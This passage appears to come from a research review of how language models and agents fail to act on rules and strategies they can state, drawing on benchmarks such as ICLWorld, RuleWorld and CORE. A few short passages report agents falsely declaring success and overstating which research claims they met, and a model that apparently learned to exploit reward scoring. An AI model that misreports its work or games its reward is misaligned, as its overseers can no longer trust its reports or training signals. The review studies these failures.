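A model may also intend to follow a strategy but lack the ability. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compared how much reasoning models said they intended to explore with how exploratory their chosen experiments were. Stated intention had no correlation with the experiments' novelty or rarity, and a weak positive correlation with how much new ground they covered. The researchers concluded that the models did act on their intentions but were poor at finding informative experiments, which they call an intention-ability gap.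 But in the bandit games, exploring takes no skill, because the model only has to press a button it has listed as untried.

Finally, the shortcut may have been a reasonable reading of an ambiguous task. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that models often settle early on a poor option when the prompt doesn't tell them to explore, which may reflect the instructions more than the models. The instructions in the main test explicitly told Gemma to act according to UCB. But the usual goal of the game is to maximize total reward, and with few presses left, trying a new button may not increase that total.

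Greedy play did not always lead to worse results, either. In games with 20 buttons, the untrained 9B and 27B models lost less reward over 50 presses than UCB did. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short games, because UCB spends its first 20 presses trying each button once. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) objects more generally that existing evidence for a gap between knowing and doing rarely shows how much the gap harms performance, and that some studies compare agents with a reference player who has information the agents lack. The comparison with UCB avoids the second problem because UCB sees only the rewards that Gemma saw. But the 58% measures only how often Gemma departed from the rule, and some of those departures may have raised its total reward in short games with many buttons.

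## Manuals, professional rules and agents that act

Many jobs have written rules. A hospital coder uses a manual to turn a patient's record into diagnosis codes, and a lawyer works out a recommended sentence from published guidelines. The worker has to find the right rules among thousands and apply them in the right order, but doesn't have to recall them from memory.

*Tasks over Application Manuals* (Soni, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from these two jobs. The coding part has 1,000 discharge summaries from US hospital stays, averaging 12.85 diagnosis codes each. Its manual consists of 120 pages of guidelines, a 1,304-page index and a 1,942-page list of codes. The sentencing part has 200 federal cases from 2021 to 2025. The solver must calculate the offence level, a number that helps determine the recommended prison term.

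### A sentencing case worked through

One case involves three offences: conspiracy to commit bank fraud, aggravated identity theft, and conspiracy to produce or distribute marijuana. The conspirators ran up credit card debts under stolen and invented identities and put the proceeds into a marijuana business. The solver looks up which guideline governs each offence and makes the adjustments the facts support.

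| Step | Working | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Bank fraud | 7 (base) + 16 (size of loss) + 2 (number of victims) + 2 (sophisticated means) + 3 (role) | 30 |
| Marijuana | 24 (base) + 2 (keeping premises for drugs) + 3 (role) | 29 |
| Combining the two | 30 (the higher level) + 2 | 32 |
| Accepting responsibility | 32 − 3 | 29 |

The combining step follows a points system. The more serious offence counts as one unit, and the other adds a second unit because it is only one level lower. A table in the manual converts two units into two extra levels. The calculation excludes the identity theft.

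The arithmetic is easy, but the solver has to know that each step exists. Someone who skips the combining rule gets 27, and someone who forgets the final reduction gets 32.

### GPT-5 with the manuals open

Soni and colleagues tested only GPT-5, a 2025 model, and gave it access to the manuals in four ways. The model either received one batch of relevant passages, searched for passages repeatedly, browsed the manuals section by section, or ran as several copies that each handled one stage.

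| Access to the manual | Coding: exact match | Coding: precision | Coding: recall | Sentencing: exact match | Sentencing: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One batch of passages | 1% | 52% | 33% | 7.5% | 2.87 levels |
| Repeated search | 1% | 59% | 37% | 11% | 2.80 levels |
| Browsing | 1% | 58.9% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 3.04 levels |
| Team of copies | 0.7% | 59.9% | 27.4% | 14.5% | 2.34 levels |

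The 1% for coding is an exact-match score, which is a harsh measure for long lists. If each code had a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others, only about 1% of lists would be perfect. Recall is more informative, and by that measure GPT-5 found at most 37% of the codes that the hospitals had assigned. Some of the shortfall may come from the prompts for both search methods, which told the model to leave out a code when in doubt. Coders also disagree with one another, and nobody measured how often a second coder would have matched the hospital's list.

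In sentencing, the average error is about the size of one missed adjustment. The reference answers are open to some dispute here too, because Soni and colleagues took them from sentencing memoranda, preferring the government's, and a memorandum presents one side's proposal. Human reviewers confirmed that the case documents supported the answers, but another lawyer might defend a different number. The team of copies returned nothing in 35 of the 200 cases because a content filter blocked the text of the statutes. If its score of 14.5% counts those cases as wrong, it got 17.6% of the other 165 right.

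Soni and colleagues examined 50 failed runs of the browsing method, 25 from each job, and labelled the first visible error in each. They classed 38 as globally inconsistent and 7 as incomplete. The other 5, all in sentencing, lacked a required element such as a mandatory reduction.

Many of the runs labelled "globally inconsistent" failed at concept identification, although the label suggests that the model knew the rules and lost track of them. In medical coding, which supplied 22 of the 38, the label usually means that GPT-5 chose the wrong index term or family of codes early on and then worked coherently from it. In sentencing, the label covers both wrongly chosen guidelines and mistakes in combining offences. The clearest execution failures are the 12 runs that stopped early or left out a required element.

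### Finding a rule and applying it

RuleBench, a 2024 benchmark, distinguished triggering a rule (recognising that it applies) from executing it. But it supplied the relevant rules with each question, so it could not test whether a model would find them in a large collection.

*Beyond Factual Knowledge* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, August 2026) tested both abilities with a benchmark called RuleWorld. Its 4.94 million rules are deliberately arbitrary, so models cannot rely on common sense. Some questions need one rule, some combine several independent questions, and some need a chain of two to four steps in which each result triggers the next rule. The table gives accuracy for two models given 1,000 rules in the prompt, either in English or in logical notation.

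| Model and format | One rule | Independent questions | Chain of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, English | 80% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5, logic | 98% | 86% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | 83% | 86% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 90% | 91% | 51% |

Chains are clearly the hardest. The scores for independent questions include partial credit for each part, which helps explain why some are higher than the scores for a single rule.

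To separate finding rules from applying them, Yu and colleagues gave three other models (Qwen3-32B, GPT-5.1 and a DeepSeek-V3.2 model) only the rules that each question needed. The models scored between 74% and 90%. With 1,000 rules in the prompt, they averaged between 46% and 67% on the same mix of questions. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in finding the rules, but the models still lost marks when they didn't have to search.

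Some of those remaining losses may come from ambiguous rules. In one published failure, a huge cat "believes" a medium duck, which sends the duck to a royal court. The court makes the duck severely depressed, and depression makes it get two eternal souls. A medium duck starts with 10 muddy livers, and a duck that gains one eternal soul will get three more livers, so the reference answer is 10 + 2 × 3 = 16. The model correctly derived that the duck gets two souls, but answered 10 because the last rule applies when a duck "gains" souls and this duck only "gets" them.

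Yu and colleagues count this as a failure to recognise that the two words are equivalent. But the prompt doesn't state that they are, or that a rule about one soul applies twice when there are two. A literal reading is defensible when the rules are as arbitrary as cats sending ducks to court by believing them. Yu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on worked answers. It scored 71–72% on the chains, above both models in the table, and may have done better partly because it had learned these conventions.

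### Asking an agent about the rule before it acts

*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) provides the most direct comparison of identification and execution. It tests agents, which are language models that carry out a task through a series of actions, on 160 tasks. Of these, 110 take place in web applications or on a computer desktop, and 50 use a simulated two-armed robot at a table.

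Every task has a goal and three versions of an invented rule about how to reach it. In one computer task, the agent rewrites three customers' notification drafts and sends them back. Version A requires a lower-case first letter and capitals for the rest, version B requires the reverse, and version C requires a capital at the start of every word. In one robot task, each version sets a different order for putting four coloured blocks into a box. All three versions start from the same situation, so an agent that acts from habit can satisfy at most one of them.

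The agent receives the rule either as text or as a video of someone applying it without explanation. After the agent has inspected the video and before it acts, the experimenters use a separate branch of the conversation to ask a multiple-choice question about the rule. The agent that performs the task never sees this exchange, so the question cannot remind it of the rule. Once the agent stops, a program checks the final state of the application or the simulated table against the rule.

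The experimenters also gave three models the goal but not the rule. The models completed 3–8% of the computer tasks and none of the robot tasks. Their few successes came from sensible defaults that happened to match the rule, such as keeping the newer of two conflicting records. Success on these tasks therefore nearly always depends on using the rule.

In the main experiment, six models attempted all 160 tasks under version C. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 82% of the computer tasks, whether it received the rule as text or as video. GPT-6 Astra completed 76% with text and 77% with video. Both models completed only 24–28% of the robot tasks. The other four completed at most 36% of the computer tasks and 12% of the robot tasks.

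Models can also succeed by copying the video. On 13 easy computer tasks, the four weaker models completed 84.6% when the situation matched the video exactly, but 46.2% when it contained new items. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra fell only from 100% to an average of 88.5%.

The comparison with the rule questions used 54 of the tasks, with video demonstrations and all three rule versions. It covered three models, not including Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of the questions about computer tasks correctly but completed 57.7% of the matching runs. For robot tasks, the figures were 98.0% and 19.6%. GLM-5.3-Flash, a weaker model, answered every question about the robot tasks correctly but completed 5.9% of the runs.

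### Why success lags behind the answers

A multiple-choice question is easier than the task because the model only has to recognise the right rule among the options, while the acting agent has to infer it from the video. Trouble inferring the rule does not seem to explain why GPT-6 Astra failed some tasks, since a written rule did not help it. On the same computer tasks under version C, it completed 67.6% with text and 75.7% with video. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 24.3% with text and 8.1% with video, so it probably did have trouble inferring the rule.

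The tasks also require much more than following the rule. In the medium and hard computer tasks, the rule applies to one part of a longer job, and a mistake in any part makes the run a failure. In the main experiment, 27% of GPT-6 Astra's failed computer runs earned partial credit for correctly following at least part of the rule. The others earned none, either because the agent broke the rule or because it never reached the part where the rule applied.

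GPT-6 Astra's results under the three versions help separate the effect of the rule from that of the surrounding work.

| Tasks completed | Version A | Version B | Version C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer (37 tasks) | 18 | 18 | 28 | 14 |
| Robot (17 tasks) | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

If success under one version were independent of success under another, GPT-6 Astra would have completed about seven computer tasks under all three versions. It completed 14, so some tasks were evidently within its ability under any of the rules, and others were too hard under all of them. This supports the view that the surrounding work causes many of the failures.

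The rule also matters, because GPT-6 Astra completed ten more computer tasks under version C than under either of the other versions, even though the goal and starting situation were the same. Misidentified rules can't account for the difference, since the model answered only three of the 111 questions about these tasks wrong. Some rules may take more effort to carry out, and chance could explain part of the difference because each task was run only once per version.

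The paper's abstract describes GPT-6 Astra's 38% success rate under all three versions as half its rate under a single rule. It is half the rate under version C, but about two thirds of the average over the three versions. Claude Opus 5.5's 82% comes from version C alone, so its success rate under the other two is unknown.

The three versions could be used to test for heuristic substitution, much like the test that revealed Gemma's greedy choices in the bandit games. If agents fall back on a habit, their failed runs should often end in the same state that they produce when they have no rule. Liu, Li and colleagues do not report that comparison. They do mention that when models labelled problems by difficulty, they followed rules about the number of examples on the screen more often than a rule about whether the problem's ID was odd or even. That could reflect a preference for familiar criteria,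 but it is a single example.

Difficulty manipulating objects is the obvious alternative explanation for the robot's failures. The agent sees the table through three cameras and moves each arm by pressing buttons and entering distances and angles. It never receives the objects' positions. In the published example, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered the question about the order of the coloured blocks and picked up the right block first. But the block didn't settle into its place in the box, and the agent gave up after several attempts to grip it again.

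GPT-6 Astra gave up in 76% of its failed robot runs, which suggests that it usually detected that the task was unfinished. Claude Opus 5.5 mistakenly declared success in 56% of its failures. Liu, Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-6 Astra's problem lies in execution. That is fair in the ordinary sense of the word, but an agent that cannot place a block in a box would fail with or without a rule to apply.

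A suitable control would accept the blocks in any order, to measure manipulation alone. The runs without a rule are not such a control, because the program still checked them against the rule, which the agent had not seen. Until someone runs that control, the gap between 98.0% and 19.6% is weak evidence about applying rules. The computer results are better evidence, although part of the gap there also comes from the surrounding work.

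### Actions that contradict the agent's own report

Okcu, Wang and colleagues studied a simpler setting in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (October 2026). The small model gpt-oss-20b moved one cell at a time through a grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. In three published cases it walked into a wall, although it correctly reported that the way was blocked when asked separately. The moves require no skill, so these cases avoid the problem with the robot. But the model may not have used what it could report when it chose its move.

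The researchers also measured the mismatch over 3,194 decisions. They trained probes to read from the model's internal activity where it might be, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They then fitted a second model to its past choices to estimate how much it valued each position. The belief–action gap is the value that the agent gives up by its own lights:

belief–action gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the chosen action

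If moving left has an expected value of 2.0 and the agent moves up, with an expected value of 1.5, the gap is 0.5. The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The probes identified its exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, so reasoning did not appear to give it a clearer picture of the grid. Okcu and colleagues therefore suggest that reasoning helps the model act on the information it has.

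That conclusion depends on the estimated values, which predict the model's actions poorly. On positions held back from fitting, they predicted 29.2% of its immediate actions, when guessing among four directions would get 25%. After reasoning, they predicted 45.2%. The larger gap before reasoning may therefore mean only that the estimates did not capture the model's preferences. The three wall collisions are easier to interpret, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

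### Long projects with good plans

Some professional work has no manual, so the solver must choose a suitable method and then carry it out. Liu, Huang and colleagues (April 2026) studied this in *How Far Are We?* using 97 problems from a Chinese postgraduate contest in mathematical modelling. Contestants turn an open-ended practical problem into equations, solve them and report the results.

The researchers divided each problem into subtasks and each subtask into seven stages. A language model drafted specific criteria for every stage, and experts verified them. In a subtask about radar measurements, for example, code must correctly convert the measurements to a common coordinate system to meet one criterion. A model judge then scored the reports out of 10. Its overall scores agreed fairly well with those of contest medallists (0.673 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), while scores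 from an older, generic rubric hardly agreed with them (0.012).

The study tested Qwen models with 7 to 235 billion parameters, two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2, and OpenAI's o4-mini, all from 2025 or earlier. It describes their scores as near expert level for identifying and formulating the problem. Scores typically fell to 4–6 for making assumptions, constructing the model and solving it, and to 2–3 for code and analysis of results. Among the Qwen models, increasing the size from 7 to 72 billion parameters improved scores in the early stages but made little difference to solving, code or analysis.

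One report on tracking a moving target by radar shows the pattern, although its early scores, averaged over its four subtasks, stay high longer than usual.

| Stage | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Identifying the problem | 8.1 |
| Formulating it | 7.9 |
| Making assumptions | 7.9 |
| Constructing the model | 8.5 |
| Solving the model | 5.0 |
| Writing code | 1.3 |
| Analysing the results | 2.9 |

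The generic rubric had scored the same report between 8.5 and 9 on every criterion. The report described advanced filtering methods at length, but its code did not run and it tested none of them on the data.

Liu, Huang and colleagues call this a comprehension-execution gap. Much of the gap is missing work, which is a failure of execution but not heuristic substitution. The judge cited a lack of usable code in 58% to 89% of the subtasks with low code scores, depending on the model. It scored only the written report and had to treat anything absent from it as not done.

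The size of the drop is also hard to interpret, because each stage has its own criteria and those for code may be stricter. Although the paper is titled as a comparison with human experts, it gives no stage scores for reports written by people. Human contestants might also lose more marks on code than on describing the problem.

*ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) found a similar pattern among agents that could run their own experiments. Nine systems attempted the same research project, taken from a published paper on predicting movement from brain recordings. Each worked through seven stages, from reviewing the literature to writing a paper, and had to establish ten claims, four about what the method must do and six about what the experiments must show.

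Every system's average score, across two runs and two model judges, was lower for carrying out the experiments than for design and planning. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's coding agent Codex scored 55.7 out of 100 for planning and 40.5 for experiments. Both scores rose with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, to 75.2 and 56.1, but the gap remained. Systems with added research skills or a built-in research workflow did not reliably do better.

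Some of the shortfall probably began in the plans. When the researchers gave general-purpose agents the original paper's output from the earlier stages, overall scores rose in every run. An agent that faithfully carries out a flawed plan will get poor results, and the stage score will show this as weak execution.

The ten claims provide a clearer test because each has a fixed criterion for success. In the first run, systems reported success on as many as eight claims, but none met the criteria for more than four. Repeated attempts at an unmet claim rarely succeeded. The evidence comes from a single project, and language models judged which claims were met. However, the gap between what the systems reported and what they achieved does not depend on comparing scores from different stages.

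## Training and tools that narrow the gap

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers, and often reward only a correct final answer. This raises scores, but the reward doesn't show which concept a problem requires or where to apply it in the solution.

### What a final-answer reward leaves out

In a common training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model attempts each problem several times. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its advantage is

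Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With one right answer in four, the right attempt gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same value, so a solution that states the right rule and then makes an execution slip loses credit for the rule as well as for the slip. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

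The reward can also reinforce a generic heuristic. Averaging the two speeds fails in the cyclist problem above, but it gives the right answer if the cyclist rides for an hour at each speed. A training set made up only of problems like the second would reward averaging every time.

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* used 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B to estimate how often steps get the wrong credit. In solutions with correct answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and half of these solutions contained at least one wrong step. In solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were correct.

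Some right answers may come from memory. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on final-answer rewards. Its solutions sometimes jumped from an invalid derivation to the correct result, a jump the researchers call a "miracle step". They had the model list its 64 most likely answers without reasoning. The list included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flawed solutions. The researchers suspect memorisation, but acknowledge that the link is only a correlation.

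### A textbook as a source of concepts

In *CORE*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to add the missing information to training. They started from a Chinese algebra textbook whose chapters pair concepts with exercises, and translated it into English so that models were less likely to have seen it. This gave them 236 concept texts and 140 multiple-choice exercises.

When GPT-4o failed an exercise through a conceptual error, Gao and colleagues asked it to describe the underlying concept. They report that it did so accurately in most cases, but give no count. One exercise concerned the rational root theorem. If a fraction p/q in lowest terms solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, then p divides the constant term and q divides the leading coefficient. For example, 2/3 solves 3x − 2 = 0. The exercise swapped the roles of numerator and denominator, and GPT-4o followed the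 familiar pattern and got it wrong, although it could state the theorem correctly. Their example prompt names the concept, so the probe tested whether GPT-4o could state a concept, not whether it would select it for the problem.

To measure the problem on a larger scale, Qwen2.5-72B wrote five to eight multiple-choice quizzes on each concept. GPT-4o screened the 1,200 candidates, leaving 1,110. Models answered each quiz in its original form and in three versions with the options reordered, and passed a quiz only if they got all four right. The column for independent errors is the single-attempt score raised to the fourth power.

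| Model | One attempt, original order | One attempt, all four orders | All four if errors were independent | Majority vote, original order | Majority vote, all four orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 74.3% | 45.9% | 30.5% | 87.0% | 76.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 57.8% | 36.3% | 11.2% | 70.2% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.8% | 20.3% | 4.0% | 70.9% | 46.8% |

Gao and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of heavy reliance on shallow heuristics. But any solver that sometimes guesses is less likely to get four answers right than one, even if the options stay in the same order. A fairer control would repeat each quiz four times without reordering the options. The drops of 11 to 26 points under majority voting are better evidence that order matters, because voting removes much of the random variation.

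### Three ways to train on the quizzes

CORE-Base is ordinary GRPO on the quizzes, with four attempts at each. The other two variants intervene only when all four attempts fail, leaving GRPO with nothing to learn from.

In CORE-CR, the model tries again with the concept text in its prompt, and the new attempts replace some of the failed ones. Each new attempt earns its usual reward plus a bonus:

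R′ = R + 0.4

The published formula adds the bonus even if the new answer is wrong. If a group of four contains one replacement and all four answers are wrong, the rewards are 0.4, 0, 0 and 0, and the replacement's advantage is 1.73, the same as if it had been right. In their conference abstract, Gao and colleagues describe reinforcing attempts that correctly apply the concept, so the actual procedure may have been stricter.

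CORE-KL trains the model to behave without the concept text as it does with it. The model writes a solution with the concept in its prompt. At each token t of that solution, training compares two sets of probabilities for the next token: Pₜ, with the concept in the prompt, and Qₜ, without it. The difference enters the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

loss = GRPO loss + λ × Σₜ KL(Pₜ ‖ Qₜ)

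KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P ln(P / Q)

The second sum runs over all possible next tokens. Suppose there are only two, and the concept raises the probability of one of them from 50% to 80%. The divergence is then 0.8 ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2 / 0.5), or about 0.19. The divergence is zero where the concept doesn't change the probabilities. The weight λ is 0.03 if the guided solution is correct and 0.005 if it is wrong.

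### What CORE improved

The trained models received no concept text during testing. The table gives majority-vote accuracy for Qwen2-Math-7B. TheoremQA tests whether models can apply theorems from mathematics, science and finance.

| Training | Textbook exercises | TheoremQA | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 34.6% | 69.1% | 28.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.0% | 44.2% | 59.4% | 19.7% |
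| CORE-Base | 50.7% | 40.4% | 71.1% | 33.9% |
| CORE-CR | 52.1% | 42.3% | 71.4% | 34.5% |
| CORE-KL | 55.7% | 44.2% | 70.5% | 32.9% |

Much of the improvement came from practice on the quizzes. CORE-Base gained 4.3 points on the textbook exercises and 5.8 on TheoremQA, compared with 9.3 and 9.6 for CORE-KL. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, matched CORE-KL on TheoremQA but lowered scores on MATH and OlympiadBench by about nine points each. CORE's main advantage over supervised fine-tuning is therefore that it did not damage the model's other abilities.

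The gains also come from small numbers of questions. CORE-KL solved 78 of the 140 textbook exercises, up from 65. TheoremQA has 800 questions, but all the reported scores on it match fractions from 18/52 to 23/52. If the test used only 52 questions, the 9.6-point gain is five more correct answers. On three other models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, CORE-CR raised average scores across nine benchmarks by 0.3 to 0.8 points.

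To check whether the training had changed how the model uses concepts, Gao and colleagues read the solutions to 19 exercises that both CORE-CR and CORE-KL solved but the untrained model or CORE-Base missed. In 10, both solutions correctly used the target concept without any sign of guessing or pattern matching. The other nine were mixed. Gao and colleagues did not report the same check for the untrained model's correct answers, so it is unclear how much of this concept use was new.

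One published case concerns orthogonal matrices, which give the identity matrix when multiplied by their own transpose. Even with the definition in its prompt, CORE-Base answered that multiplying such a matrix by any nonzero number k keeps it orthogonal. But multiplying the scaled matrix by its transpose gives k² times the identity. CORE-KL correctly chose the statement that the product AB of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal. Its explanation was that the columns of AB must be orthogonal unit vectors because they are combinations of orthogonal unit vectors, which doesn't follow.

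Gao and colleagues also tried rewarding concept use directly. Another copy of Qwen2-Math-7B checked each solution and added 0.4 to the reward if the solution explicitly and correctly invoked the concept, even if the final answer was wrong. The model trained this way scored below CORE-CR on six of seven benchmarks and beat CORE-Base only on OlympiadBench, by 0.3 points. The checker probably shared many of the trained model's weaknesses.

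CORE may improve both identification and execution, since the tested model has to select the concept and apply it, but the scores don't measure the two separately. The quizzes cover the same concepts as the textbook exercises, and none of the tests supplied an unfamiliar rule. As with reinforcement learning on bandit games, it is unclear whether CORE makes the model better at following a rule it has just read or written.

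### Credit for individual steps

A process reward scores the steps of a solution, either alongside its answer or instead of it. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* used GPT-5 to write criteria for each training problem by comparing right and wrong solutions. During training, a judge model checked whether a solution met each criterion and identified the step the criterion concerned. The reward for that criterion applied only to the tokens of that step.

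| Reward | Qwen3-8B, average of six mathematics benchmarks | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| Criteria, one score for the whole solution | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Criteria, scored step by step | 72.5 | 75.8 |

Scoring each step separately, rather than giving the whole solution one score, added about three points, so it matters how credit is assigned within a solution. OracleLadder compared two training runs and found no such benefit from rewarding milestones, but the runs also differed in other ways.

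*VeriGate* (2026) warns that learned step-scorers can be biased and that models can learn to exploit them. Qwen3-8B seems to have learned to exploit whole-solution scoring. On AIME 2025 problems, its self-correction phrases rose from 0.9 per response before training to 25.4 afterward. Step-by-step scoring reduced this to 14.8, still far above the original level.

Mang and colleagues trained a small model to score whole solutions against criteria written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen3-4B made 50 miracle steps when trained on these scores, compared with 175 when trained on final-answer rewards, but errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini also judged these solutions, but a human check found no sign that it favoured the new model. The measure is generous because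 a problem counts even if Gemini passes only one flawed solution by mistake.

Step rewards can improve both identification and execution, because the criteria can cover the choice of method as well as the calculation. Both studies mainly tested competition mathematics similar to the training problems, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar rules.

### Turning procedures into worked examples

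Another approach is to train a model on solutions that already apply the procedure. Dong, Zhao and Xu (2026), in *From Execution to Capability*, did this for scientific programming. They compared successful and failed programs from a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and had another model write general procedures from the differences, such as how to check the shapes of arrays. They then added the procedures to the prompts of that model and a 27-billion-parameter one.

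The 27B model also used the procedures to write worked code, and the 9B model was trained on that code. A control version of the 9B model was trained on code that the 27B model wrote without the procedures. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Solved, of 80 problems | Solved, of 30 held-out problems | Held-out sub-steps correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27B | 12 | 1 | 36.4% |
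| 27B, procedures in prompt | 17 | 4 | 42.1% |
| 9B | 7 | 1 | 29.3% |
| 9B, procedures in prompt | 7 | 2 | 27.1% |
| 9B, trained on ordinary worked code | 11 | 2 | 26.4% |
| 9B, trained on code written with procedures | 16 | 3 | 27.9% |

The written procedures helped only the larger model, possibly because the smaller one could not turn general advice into code. Training on worked code more than doubled the number of problems the 9B model solved, but most of that gain came from the 50 problems used to develop the method. On the held-out problems, using the procedures led to only one more solved problem than in the control.

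This is an improvement in execution, because the trained model receives no procedure and doesn't have to name one. It may not have become better at following written rules, because it did worse when Dong and colleagues put the procedures back in its prompt.

### Choosing what to do before answering

Models often fail to apply a check that they can perform when asked. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, collected flawed science questions from university students. In one, Jake holds 561 of the 543 club cards in a collection and returns 111. GPT-4 calculated 543 − 561 + 111 and answered 93, although it identified the contradiction when asked whether the question had a problem.

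Qwen2.5-72B flagged 95.0% of 1,000 flawed questions when asked directly whether they were flawed, but only 10.8% when simply asked to answer them. The 95.0% is hard to interpret because the test contained no sound questions, so a model that called every question flawed would have scored 100%.

Ahn and colleagues then trained Qwen on its own responses, each beginning with a marker for either validating the question or answering it. The training loss gave the marker as much weight as the average over the rest of the response. The trained model flagged 67.8% of the flawed questions without a hint, and its scores on two ordinary reasoning benchmarks barely changed.

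The marker may not have produced the gain. Training on thousands of diagnoses might have worked nearly as well without it, although removing the marker's extra weight did lower the scores in one experiment. In a further analysis, apparently of a version trained on GPT-4's outputs, 25.1% of responses to flawed questions opened with the marker for answering but then diagnosed the flaw anyway. Given 187 sound questions about causation, that version also responded to 12.8% with a diagnosis instead of an answer.

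The method mainly improves execution, because it gets the model to use a check it can already perform. The test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so the gain may not carry over to other kinds of flaw.

*PaperGuide* also separates a decision from its execution by training small models to draft a plan before they search a scientific paper. Compared with a standard reinforcement learning method, it raised accuracy by only 0.5% for a 3B model and 1.7% for a 7B model. The plan reward depends on the model's confidence in the plan's wording and on the final answer. Neither this reward nor the solution reward measures whether the later steps follow the plan.

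### Longer reasoning before acting

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, asked 18 models which tools a task needed, and separately had them carry out the task. They define the gap as the share of tasks where a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the share where it judged wrongly but acted correctly. A negative gap means the model's actions were right more often than its judgements.

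| Model | Every part needs a tool | Some parts need a tool | No part needs a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, standard | 42.6 | −4.4 | −37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 2.0 | −9.2 | 6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | 10.0 | −6.0 | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 3.9 | −13.9 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1 | 56.0 | 35.4 |

On tasks where every part needed a tool, both versions of Qwen3-235B almost always judged the need correctly, so the drop in the gap from 42.6 points for the standard version to 2.0 for the reasoning version came from better execution. The reasoning version's percentages are consistent with 255 tasks rather than the full 310. Even if it had judged the 55 missing tasks correctly and acted wrongly on all of them, its gap would be about 19 points, still less than half the standard version's.

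Elsewhere, reasoning did not close the gap. On tasks where only some parts needed a tool, Qwen's gap was small because its reasoning version got both the judgement and the action wrong 80% of the time. When a task needed no tool, GPT-5.5 recognised this 68.1% of the time, but still used a tool in two thirds of the cases it recognised. It solved 86.7% of these tasks, so many of the unnecessary calls probably added time without making the answer wrong. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) found that training models to reason better increased tool hallucination, even when the training covered only mathematics.

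Deciding whether to use a tool differs from applying an unfamiliar rule, so the misconception study is better evidence that longer reasoning can help with such rules. Even with thinking, however, nearly half of Qwen3-80B's answers failed to match the student's.

### Handing execution to a program

A computer can carry out steps that a model would get wrong. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the benefit of writing code from the benefit of running it. They tested six smaller or older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, on 1,113 problems such as long arithmetic and finding routes through networks.

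| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The model reasons in ordinary language | 17.2% |
| The model writes Python code and works through it itself | 17.4% |
| A computer runs the same code | 48.8% |

Since the code was the same, the 31-point gain came entirely from more reliable execution. Even when a computer ran the code, 51.2% of answers were wrong, presumably because many of the programs were incorrect.

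A computer can execute an unfamiliar rule as easily as a familiar one if the model can write the rule as code. *ARCANA* (2026) uses this approach on grid puzzles. A model infers a rule from examples, writes it as a program and runs the program on the examples to see whether the rule fits. Running the program tests the rule as well as executing it, but some of the benchmark's rules are hard to express in code.

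Letting a model use code can also lead it to avoid the concept. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested seven models on 1,000 competition problems for which code is useful but not sufficient. Code raised o4-mini's accuracy from 45.1% to 64.4%, and average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. But in one example, a model with code searched numerically for a minimum that it had derived mathematically without code. With code, the models' errors also shifted from arithmetic towards logic and unsupported assumptions.

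Reasoning declined slightly on average. Correct solutions omitted 48.8% of the reference steps when the models used code and 46.2% when they did not. Some of this difference may arise because the models solved more of the harder problems with code.

A proof checker such as Lean is stricter, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. A numerical search over some cases would not pass as a proof about all of them. But the checker checks the proof only against the formal statement it is given, so someone still has to check that the statement expresses the original problem.
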